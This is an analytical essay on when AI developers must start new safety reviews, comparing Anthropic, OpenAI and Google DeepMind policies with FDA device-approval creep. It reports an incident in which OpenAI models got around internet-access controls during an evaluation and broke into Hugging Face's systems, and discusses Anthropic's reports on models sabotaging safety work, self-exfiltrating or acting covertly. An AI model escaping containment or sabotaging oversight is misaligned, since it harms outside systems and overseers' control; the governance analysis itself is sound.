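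Early nuclear regulators relied on a containment building strong enough to hold whatever a serious accident released. After reactors grew much larger, regulators no longer considered containment guaranteed, and they put more emphasis on preventing the core from melting, for instance with better emergency cooling. The increase in scale had undermined the safeguard on which earlier approvals depended. Testing could not settle whether containment would hold, because a meltdown can follow many courses, and even several deliberate meltdowns would probably have been inconclusive.

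The modified method also requires more of the people using it. In Lindblom's account, participants can correct one another's errors unknowingly while pursuing their own interests. Morone and Woodhouse's regulators have to arrange in advance to discover errors and survive them. These arrangements answer much of Goodin, Waldner and Lustick's objections about delays and thresholds, if regulators suspect the right hazard early enough to test for it. People had released ozone-depleting and greenhouse gases for many years before anyone recognized a possible problem.

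The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. Morone and Woodhouse started by observing that the United States had suffered no catastrophe from these technologies, but they acknowledged that this might be luck, or that some of the harm might not have appeared yet. Their best case, recombinant DNA, was also the easiest, because its risks were easier to contain and test than the others. They were much less confident about the greenhouse effect, where precautions would have interfered with activities that a rich, populous society depends on.

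### What has lasted

By the 1990s, scholars were losing interest in incrementalism as a complete theory. One difficulty was that they could not agree on what the word meant. According to David Lowery's encyclopedia entry *Incrementalism*, William Berry counted at least twelve meanings in 1990 and proposed abandoning the concept. Lowery thinks punctuated equilibrium, a theory Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put forward in 1993, has partly replaced incrementalism. They argued that policies barely change for long periods, because governments can attend to only a few major issues at once, and then change abruptly when an issue gets attention.

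In his 2015 assessment, Bendor argued that scholars had mostly, and mistakenly, treated Lindblom's theory as a description of how governments behave. Lindblom was doing applied theory, which is designed to help people solve problems. Judged as applied theory, his criticism of the root method has lasted better than his positive advice.

Bendor found that three parts of that advice are still widely used: searching near the present solution, adapting it repeatedly, and drawing on many minds. People often add a rule from the root method, which is to choose the best available option by an explicit measure.

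That addition matters when small steps accumulate. A program that plans delivery routes may start with a poor route and improve it by swapping two stops at a time. Each swap is a small step from the current route, as Lindblom would have recommended. But the program scores every route by its total length, so anyone can compare the latest route with the first, even after a thousand swaps.

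## What makes AI developers start a new safety review?

The route-planning program can measure the whole route after every swap because measuring takes little computation. A full safety assessment of an AI model takes far more work, and developers change their models too often to repeat it every time, so they need a rule for when to do one. A *review trigger* is the amount of change or elapsed time that requires a developer to do a new full assessment.

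Developers also have to choose what to compare a new model with. They can use a *rolling reference*, comparing each model with the latest release or approval, so the point of comparison moves with each step. Or they can use a *fixed reference*, comparing every new model with the same named model or standard.

Anthropic's rules are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. OpenAI has two sets of rules. It last updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and in May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September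 2025.

| Developer | What triggers a review | What it compares the new model with | Who decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last Risk Report; a public model "significantly more capable" than those already analyzed; an internal model with significantly higher risks | Models whose risks it has already analyzed in public; fixed capability thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in one case | Risk Reports with some redactions, analyses of single models, system cards |
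| OpenAI | A new frontier model; a big advance in an agent; a significant change in how people can use a model; a surprising gain from an update; a move to the next stage of deployment | The risks that existing safeguards already address; fixed capability thresholds | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | System cards, with test results and reasons for major deployments |
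| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | The first release of a new frontier model; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | The earlier version; fixed capability thresholds | A Google governance body | Model cards and reports on its framework tests |

### Anthropic's calendar and its exceptions

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, whereas it publishes a system card with each new model. Each Risk Report has a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication, and covers every model Anthropic was offering to the public on that date. If Anthropic releases a model the day after a coverage date, about seven months may pass before a Risk Report covers it, because the current report can come out 30 days after its coverage date and the next one up to six months later.

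When Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly, it has to publish a separate analysis of the new model. The earlier analyses can be in Risk Reports, system cards or other public documents.

A model that only Anthropic's staff can use needs a separate analysis if its risks significantly exceed those of every model already analyzed. In this comparison, Anthropic considers only sabotage by a misaligned model and the automation of research. It leaves out the risk that someone will use the model to make chemical or biological weapons, presumably because outsiders don't have access.

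Anthropic has to publish this analysis within 30 days of determining that the internal model qualifies. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so staff may already have been using the model for weeks. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it made such decisions and discuss whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since. This resembles Lindblom's advice to use each new step to test predictions about the last one.

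Anthropic's policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly." If the best model the company has analyzed solves 55 percent of the problems in a test and a new one solves 62 percent, the policy doesn't determine whether the seven-point gain is significant. An earlier version used a fourfold increase in effective compute as a threshold, alongside a time limit.

A numerical threshold would be easier for outsiders to check, but it might measure the wrong thing. A developer who watched only effective compute could miss a large gain in a dangerous skill that came from a modest amount of extra training. A person using judgment can respond to the gain itself, but outsiders can't easily show that Anthropic should have published an analysis when it didn't.

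### Which updates count at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report describes how a severe harm could happen, what would prevent it, and how much risk remains.

OpenAI says its framework covers, for example, every frontier model that the company plans to release and any agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. The framework also covers a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights, and an incremental update with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

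Most small updates will therefore not start a review unless they turn out to be surprisingly capable. OpenAI can learn this only by testing an update or watching people use it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses this problem by providing for lighter tests at certain points, including the release of an updated model, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them.

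The rule about existing Safeguards Reports leaves another gap. Suppose OpenAI has a report for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and an update makes the model much better at hacking but still far from Critical. Because the old report already addresses the risks of a High model, the general rule, read literally, does not cover the update. OpenAI would review it only if it fitted one of the examples. The range between High and Critical is wide, so a model could improve a lot within it.

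Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might include work by human experts or a laboratory study. If the model needs safeguards, OpenAI can reuse many from earlier deployments, and it expects most deployments to need few new ones.

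### Reviews when the use changes

OpenAI requires safety reviews before internal deployment and before release, regardless of how capable the model is. A model becomes more dangerous when it gains access to the company's internal systems, even if its capabilities haven't changed.

Before a model leaves the sealed research environment, OpenAI tests how well it behaves and how easily the company can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. In others, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI replays records of work with Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model tends to act.

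An incident in July 2026 showed the limits of reviewing models only before release. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The most active was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a release review would not have examined it. A review before internal deployment would also have come too late, because OpenAI was still testing the model in its research environment.

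A safety case for training would come earlier. In September, OpenAI published initial guidelines for such cases, covering technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave. It was still working on a framework to codify them, so the guidelines were then closer to a statement of good practice than to a trigger for a new review.

### Astra crosses a line

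OpenAI's model Astra shows how a capability threshold can start a review. On August 7, after several days of striking results in internal tests, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this only the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to get that rating.

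A threshold of this kind is fixed, so the size of Astra's improvement over the previous model did not matter. A small improvement would have had the same effect if it had carried the model past the threshold.

OpenAI's next step was less clear. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt to further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards good enough for that level. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, objects that the company restarted its largest training run on August 28 and designated Astra as Critical without having made the update. In the group's view, OpenAI was improvising the safeguards.

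OpenAI had paused some of its training and testing in the meantime, and when it announced the Critical designation, it discussed the safeguards that such a model requires. The framework is unclear about where the company has to write those safeguards down. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Varying the requirements with risk is sensible, but a threshold is more useful if people have agreed beforehand what to do when a model reaches it.

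### Standards with dates in them

Several thresholds use a particular year as their baseline. OpenAI rates a model High for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. With that baseline, the help that earlier models already gave counts too. If OpenAI compared each new model only with the last one, it might find just a small increase every time.

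OpenAI does the same for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. One sign of the Critical level is that AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

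Anthropic uses a similar baseline for new chemical and biological weapons. It asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a scarce specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Its example of a baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI, or as it ever was for an extended period without such help, and automation is a plausible cause. Both comparisons exclude the boost from recent models, so the baseline does not rise as those models improve. But applying this test requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI, which gets harder the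 longer researchers use it. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Fixed thresholds also give only a yes-or-no result, so a reviewer can report that two successive models are both below a threshold without learning how much closer the second one is. To decide whether a new public model is "significantly more capable" under its policy, Anthropic compares it with the models it has already analyzed, not with these thresholds. Each time Anthropic analyzes a stronger model, later models must be more capable to qualify.

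If another company releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also relax its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that the other company has done this and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. The capability threshold doesn't change, but the safeguards required for models that reach it can become weaker.

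### Google DeepMind and the pace of releases

Google DeepMind also has fixed standards, which it calls critical capability levels, and runs early-warning tests intended to detect when a model is getting close to one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the company among nine developers whose policies include capability thresholds.

Under the 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind assesses the risks of a new frontier model for its first release outside the company. It does another assessment for a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The framework gives no numerical threshold for "materially", just as Anthropic's gives none for "significantly".

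In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, Anthropic would release seven to fifteen models between Risk Reports. Google DeepMind's rule is better suited to fast releases in one respect, because a release can itself start an assessment without waiting for a scheduled date.

Whether a release gets a new safety review depends a lot on whether the company regards it as a new model or as a version of an old one. A new frontier model gets an assessment automatically, while a new version gets one only if someone decides that the improvement is large enough. Several models with the same family name could plausibly count as either. Frequent releases also make it harder to learn from each review. METR describes developers' plans to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after it, but a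 developer that releases a model every two weeks or so will often have to approve the next one before it has learned much from the last.

### The European rules on updates and similar models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025), which is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before a developer puts one of its most powerful models on the European market, it has to assess the model fully and explain in a Model Report why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

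The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. OpenAI mentions further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses that materially increase the risk, and serious incidents. If the developer deliberately changes the model, the Code requires it to finish the new assessment before offering the changed version in Europe.

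For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It will not update the report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. The exception for an imminent release mostly spares the developer from rewriting a report on a model it is about to replace. A developer that released a better model every two weeks could use the exception indefinitely, but each new model would still need its own report.

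The Code also allows a lighter assessment for a model that resembles one already on the market. The developer chooses a "safe reference model", normally one that it has fully assessed and found acceptable. For each type of risk, it then has to establish three things about the new model:

1. It foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick, relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
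3. It knows of no difference in the models' design, behavior or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

If the new model passes, the developer does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. This exemption relies on continuity with a reference model, subject to conditions. The condition about scores sounds strict, but the Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. How much these increases can add up over a long series of models depends partly on whether the developer keeps using the same reference model or chooses a newer one each time.

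### Who decides whether a step is large

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether one of their own triggers for a new review has been met. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides, in unclear cases, whether the *Preparedness Framework* covers a model. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can decide about deployment without the group's participation; OpenAI explains that the group cannot "filibuster".

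At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about decisions afterward. They have to approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that its models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. A large increase in capability does not by itself require their approval.

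Outside reviewers can get involved at this point, though usually not before the decision. Anthropic must get an external review if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The trust can ask for one in other cases. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important.

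The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has used its power to delay models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". According to Not For Private Gain, he added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models too, and that the company had not resisted.

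This is good evidence that a board committee can make a developer wait, although the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why. The committee's members all serve part-time, and the campaigners found no public sign that it has its own staff. To learn how much more capable OpenAI's models have become since 2024, the members would probably have to ask the company for a comparison.

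## How can steps that each pass add up to a change nobody reviewed?

Suppose a developer must do a full safety review when effective compute has risen fourfold, and each release uses 3.5 times as much as the one before. Whether the developer ever has to do a review depends on which earlier model it compares each release with. People drafting such a rule could easily leave that detail out.

With a rolling reference, each release is a 3.5-fold increase over the one before, so none needs a full review, even though four releases add up to an increase of about 150-fold. If the developer instead measures from the last fully reviewed model, the second release is a 12.25-fold increase and triggers a full review. The table assumes that the starting model had a full review.

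| Release | Total growth | Growth since the previous release | Growth since the last fully reviewed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5-fold | 3.5-fold, no review | 3.5-fold, no review |
| Second | 12.25-fold | 3.5-fold, no review | 12.25-fold, full review |
| Third | 43-fold | 3.5-fold, no review | 3.5-fold, no review |
| Fourth | 150-fold | 3.5-fold, no review | 12.25-fold, full review |

The 3.5-fold releases are an illustration, but the fourfold threshold comes from Anthropic's 2024 policy, which called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of "accumulated" improvements from later training. The word "accumulated" suggests that the company counted from the last full assessment, as in the right-hand column.

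If each step multiplies effective compute by at most *m*, then *n* steps can multiply it by up to *m*ⁿ. If the rule instead allows a gain of *m* points on a test, *n* steps can add up to *n* × *m* points. With a smaller margin, the same growth takes more steps. If each step could multiply effective compute by at most 1.5, the developer could still increase it more than 150-fold in thirteen steps.

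The formula gives the maximum increase, and a series of smaller or mixed steps will produce less. A 150-fold increase may also turn out to be harmless. It can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, although a developer could deliberately avoid a review of a 12-fold scale-up under the rolling rule by releasing a model halfway there.

The reference is the last fully reviewed model, so it stays fixed between reviews and moves forward at each one. A developer could instead keep the original model as the reference forever, but then every model from the second release on would be more than four times beyond it and need a full review. This is cautious but laborious, and a trigger that always fires doesn't help anyone decide when a review is worthwhile.

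### When a review happens and what it compares

Reviewers can meet every time a trigger requires it and still answer the wrong question. Suppose they examine every release and approve a model if it raises the yearly chance of a serious accident by no more than 10 percent compared with the last model. Each new model raises it by 9 percent, so they approve them all. After twenty reviews, a chance that began at 1 in 1,000 has risen to about 1 in 180.

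Now suppose the reviewers refuse any model with a risk above 3 in 1,000. They stop the thirteenth model, even if they know nothing about the previous twelve. So a review of absolute risk can catch an accumulated change without adding up the steps.

But the reviewers have to be able to estimate the level of risk. If they can't measure it directly, they may take their last estimate and add something for whatever has changed. Suppose they estimate that each new model raises the risk by 5 percent when it really raises it by 9. After twenty models they will think the risk is about 2.7 times what it was at the start, which is still within their limit, but it will really be 5.6 times. Their stated standard is absolute, but they apply it by comparing each model with the last, so their errors accumulate along with the risk.

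Reviewing more often can make each review less thorough. Anthropic originally required a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated improvements. It extended this to six months in 2024, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. One thorough review every six months could easily be better than two hurried ones, particularly if the hurried ones mostly check that little has changed.

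### The references in Anthropic's documents

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 uses both kinds of reference. It lists circumstances that would cast doubt on applying it to a later model, and one of them has a rolling reference. That circumstance arises if the later model was trained on at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the previous covered model in real use, or was pretrained with gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute. Three successive 4.9-fold increases would each stay below this limit but would multiply to almost 118-fold.

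Anthropic attached this condition to the claim that progress is gradual, with no dramatic leap in any single release. A rolling comparison is the right way to check that claim, because progress is gradual only if each step is small. But the condition can't show how far the latest model has moved from Opus 4, the model Anthropic had studied most closely.

Other conditions do refer to Opus 4. The report comes into doubt if a new model's reasoning improves on Opus 4's by the equivalent of three months of frontier progress at the early-2025 pace. Anthropic expected a much larger improvement to require a full revision and a new approval. The report also comes into doubt if a new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the tests of its ability to commit sabotage.

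The fixed condition would probably take effect well before the rolling one. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, an illustrative rate that Anthropic uses elsewhere, it would grow only about 1.7-fold in three months. The comparison is rough, because one condition concerns reasoning and the other concerns the scale of training, but a developer who kept to both could not advance its models very far while relying on the old report.

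According to a footnote in the report, Anthropic normally expects a new alignment audit for a newly fine-tuned model, meaning one with extra training to shape its behavior. It exempts very small "patch" runs that use less than 5 percent of the original fine-tuning compute and that it does not expect to change the model's alignment. The patch must be applied to "a previously evaluated model". Read literally, this excludes a second patch on top of an unevaluated first one. If Anthropic had written "the previous model" instead, it could have stacked patches indefinitely without a new audit.

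The current policy, version 3.4, relies more on a schedule. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report at least every six months, so it can't postpone one indefinitely by keeping each step small. But the schedule doesn't limit how much models can change between reports. If Anthropic released a model every two weeks, each with 20% more effective compute than the last, effective compute would grow more than tenfold in six months.

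The policy requires a separate analysis for a significantly more capable public model, but that analysis may never become due. System cards count as earlier analyses, so the baseline for comparison can move forward with every release. Each model along the way will at least have had some public analysis.

The analysis required in a Risk Report is a better protection than either of these triggers, because Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat. It must also acknowledge significant absolute risk even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Showing that a model is no riskier than the last one is therefore not enough. However, the policy sets no maximum for the remaining risk and requires Anthropic to explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic could find slightly more risk and slightly more benefit in each successive report,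 and decide each time to go ahead. Readers could at least compare the reports and see that the risk was rising.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes an acceleration test, which is met if the pace of progress doubles. The test doesn't measure how much progress accumulates at the expected pace. If the baseline is a ninefold effective scale-up each year, a company that kept to it for four years would reach a 6,561-fold increase without meeting the test.

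In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that constant or slowing progress would not meet the test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It said the threshold is meant to capture the start of a dramatic feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the creation of better AI. If progress is steady, the trend may continue. That is a sensible reason to test for acceleration, but it makes the test a poor guard against small steps that add up to a large change.

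The other test for the same threshold is whether a model could replace all of the company's researchers. This test depends on the level of ability, so slow progress can meet it as well as fast progress. But the bar is very high, and a model could improve enormously before reaching it.

### Medical software that gets slightly worse each time

Statisticians have studied a similar problem in medical software. A hospital might use a machine-learning program to look for signs of stroke in brain scans, and the manufacturer might want to retrain it as new scans come in. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had traditionally approved only "locked" programs, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers agree with the agency in advance on a procedure for updates, and then update their programs without further intervention.

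Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several such procedures in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They were looking for "bio-creep", a problem already known from drug trials. Some trials test only whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If researchers compare each new drug with the last one that passed, they can approve steadily worse drugs.

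The simulated program classified patients as sick or healthy. Feng and colleagues measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detected, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. An update passed only if testing showed that neither had fallen by more than 5 percentage points and at least one had improved.

In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, a manufacturer proposed updates that each lowered one of two scores by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Any single update looks like a reasonable trade, but after one in each direction, both scores are 1.25 points lower. They ran the simulation 50 times, giving the manufacturer 200 chances to propose an update in each run.

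In another simulation, the proposed updates improved at first, then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the average sensitivity, in percent, of the program in use at the end.

| Approval rule | Gradually worsening updates | Updates that improve, then worsen and improve by turns |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first program | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| Compare with the last approved program | 71.5 | 80.1 |
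| Compare with the first program | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Compare with every approved program | 77.8 | 79.9 |

With gradually worsening updates, the rolling comparison led to a final program that would miss about 285 of every 1,000 sick patients, compared with 212 for the original. This loss of about 7 percentage points is larger than the rule would have allowed in any single update.

But the fixed comparison did badly in the other simulation, where the first program was poor. Nearly any later version was acceptable by comparison, including versions much worse than the one in use. A fixed reference is less useful if it was poor to begin with or has gone out of date.

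Comparing each update with every program approved so far worked well in both simulations, but good updates took longer to pass, which lowered average sensitivity. When Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer whose updates improved both scores by 4 points each time, sensitivity averaged 75.3 percent over the whole run under this rule, against 77.1 percent under the rolling rule.

Errors can also accumulate through chance alone. Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of passing an unacceptable update. If a manufacturer submits twenty such updates and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The stricter rules therefore also limit the total chance of error over a period. Feng and colleagues found that they could not maintain this limit indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggested that experts might do a comprehensive analysis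 every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. This is close to the mixed scanning that Etzioni had recommended for government.

The simulation shows that bio-creep can happen, but not how often, because Feng and colleagues designed the worsening updates to produce it. The approvals were also automatic. A person who saw the scores fall ten times in a row might have become suspicious, even if the rules allowed each fall.

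The researchers also mostly assumed that the patients and the source of the data stayed the same. When they let the ranking of programs change over time, even their strict rule performed poorly. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only for data drawn from the same distribution throughout. People keep finding new uses for AI models, so a developer could not rely on such a guarantee.

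Another difference is that the medical programs got worse at their job, whereas the main worry about AI models is that they get better at dangerous tasks. An old reference therefore has the opposite effect. A weak first program made the medical rule too lenient, but a weak early AI model makes a limit on capability gains stricter, because every later model is far beyond it.

The parallel is closer for safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, and that rate falls by one percentage point with each new release. Reviewers might dismiss each drop as negligible. But after ten releases the model refuses only 89 percent, and eleven times as many dangerous requests get through as at the start.

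### A hip implant and its 95 ancestors

The FDA's decisions about physical devices are a real example. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a device in the United States if the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market the same way. The finding means only that the new device seems no less safe and effective than its predicate, which nobody may ever have properly tested.

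A device's use can change greatly over a chain of just a few predicates. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test, cleared in 2008, that helps doctors find where in the body a tumor began. Its predicate was a program for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, whose own predicate was a 1995 system for detecting illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA records to trace the predicates of DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal socket. The chain went back more than five decades and contained 95 devices, including 52 different socket components.

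The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. That September, Australia's national joint registry reported that an unusually high number of patients needed another operation. In 2010, according to Ardaugh and colleagues, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of patients needed one within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

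Part of the problem was that the device was compared with earlier ones one feature at a time. The ASR XL had a particular surface, metal-on-metal contact and a large ball. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that each feature resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". It meant a reviewer could find a precedent for every part of the implant even though nobody had tested the parts together.

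The devices at the start of the chain were no better than the ASR XL at the end. They were three metal hips from before 1976, which manufacturers had long since discontinued because so many patients needed repeat operations. Even a reviewer who ignored the 95 intermediate comparisons and measured the ASR XL directly against those three hips, a fixed reference, might have cleared it. Here, as in the medical simulation with its poor first program, the reviewer needed a better standard, such as the results of hip replacements in general.

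The FDA's rule about when to review a changed device is much more careful. Under *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a manufacturer who alters a device has to compare it with the most recently cleared version, even if the manufacturer has made several unreviewed changes since. The right-hand column of the table of releases shows this comparison. When the cumulative effect of the changes becomes large enough, the manufacturer should apply again. The guidance replaced a 1997 version and was not meant to change the policy significantly.

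But the application that follows uses a different comparison, between the altered device and a predicate. Better triggers alone would not have fixed this, because even when the FDA requires a review at the right time, a poor device can look acceptable next to a poor predicate.

It is less clear how often these chains end badly. Ardaugh and colleagues started from an implant that had already failed, and did not compare it with successful devices that had equally long ancestries. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) traced the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, through 50 devices in 15 product categories. That is evidence of how far the technology had moved, but not that the chain made the robot unsafe. Lefkovich and Rothenberg also think laboratory testing effectively contains small-scale creep in most cases.

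When the FDA examined the results for more than 2,000 failed metal hips, it found that they had worn more than the tests before clearance had predicted, according to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. Those tests had not reproduced the more extreme loads that a hip can face in a patient, so the agency helped to develop harsher tests. Since 2016 it has required manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips to show that the devices are safe and effective in their own right. No metal-on-metal total hip with this approval is now on the US market.

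AI developers already do more than the 510(k) procedure required. They test new models directly for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic has to assess absolute risk, whereas the FDA cleared the ASR XL hip implant without anyone having shown that it was safe in patients. The implant is a fair warning about safety cases that rest almost entirely on a continuity argument, but it is weaker evidence about those that also include good direct tests.

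The split predicate may be the more useful warning for AI. A developer might approve one model to work unattended for days, another to use the internet, and a third to change the company's own code. If a new model does all three, reviewers can find a precedent for each permission, but they have no experience of a model that can find something on the internet and spend the next two days building it into the company's systems.

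## What do the successive safety reports on Claude models show?

Researchers could trace the hip implant's ancestry because FDA records linked each device to its predicates. Anthropic has published enough safety reports for outsiders to similarly trace its argument that Claude models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, such as undermining safety research or copying themselves to outside computers.

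The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and was published with reviews by Anthropic staff and by METR. Anthropic released its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and reused that report's argument the same month in the first Risk Report.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) followed on April 7 and covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. On June 9, the company published a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. The second Risk Report came out on August 14.

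| Report | Models covered | Main claims | Use of the continuity argument | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4, extended to Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks; it can't reliably hide what it is doing; it is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Partial reassurance from experience with Sonnet 3.7 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Opus 4.6 report and first Risk Report, February 2026 | Mainly Opus 4.6, with shorter analysis of other models in the Risk Report | Models trained by current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals; tests found none in Opus 4.6; it could not have hidden them from the tests; its limits make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Part of the first claim, from experience with Opus 4.5 | Very low but not negligible |
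| Update, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The model is unlikely to attempt serious harm; monitoring and security would probably limit an attempt | Some evidence, from experience with Opus 4.6, but with less weight than before | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| System card, June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The model resembles Mythos Preview in capability and alignment; general release adds little risk | Most of the assessment, through comparison with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
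| Second Risk Report, August 2026 | Public models and two internal ones | Models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly; known and unknown misalignment will probably do little harm; safeguards will probably limit it; the list of threats is adequate | One supporting claim rests on experience with prior models | Low |

### Why the rating changed

Anthropic kept the same rating from October to February, although Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4. It wrote the February report because it had promised one for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 became the fixed point of comparison. Anthropic made this promise because it wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether each model had crossed its threshold for automated research.

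In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but still rated it riskier than earlier models because it was much more capable and people let it work more autonomously. Anthropic concluded that maintaining its current safeguards would not keep risk low as models improved, and that it had to strengthen them faster. It had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It considered these errors tolerable for Mythos Preview but not for a more capable model.

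In June, Anthropic left the rating unchanged. Mythos 5 was slightly more capable and slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview, but the company judged that these differences did not significantly raise the risk. Anthropic also continued to compare the risk with that from models before Mythos Preview, and still described it as higher.

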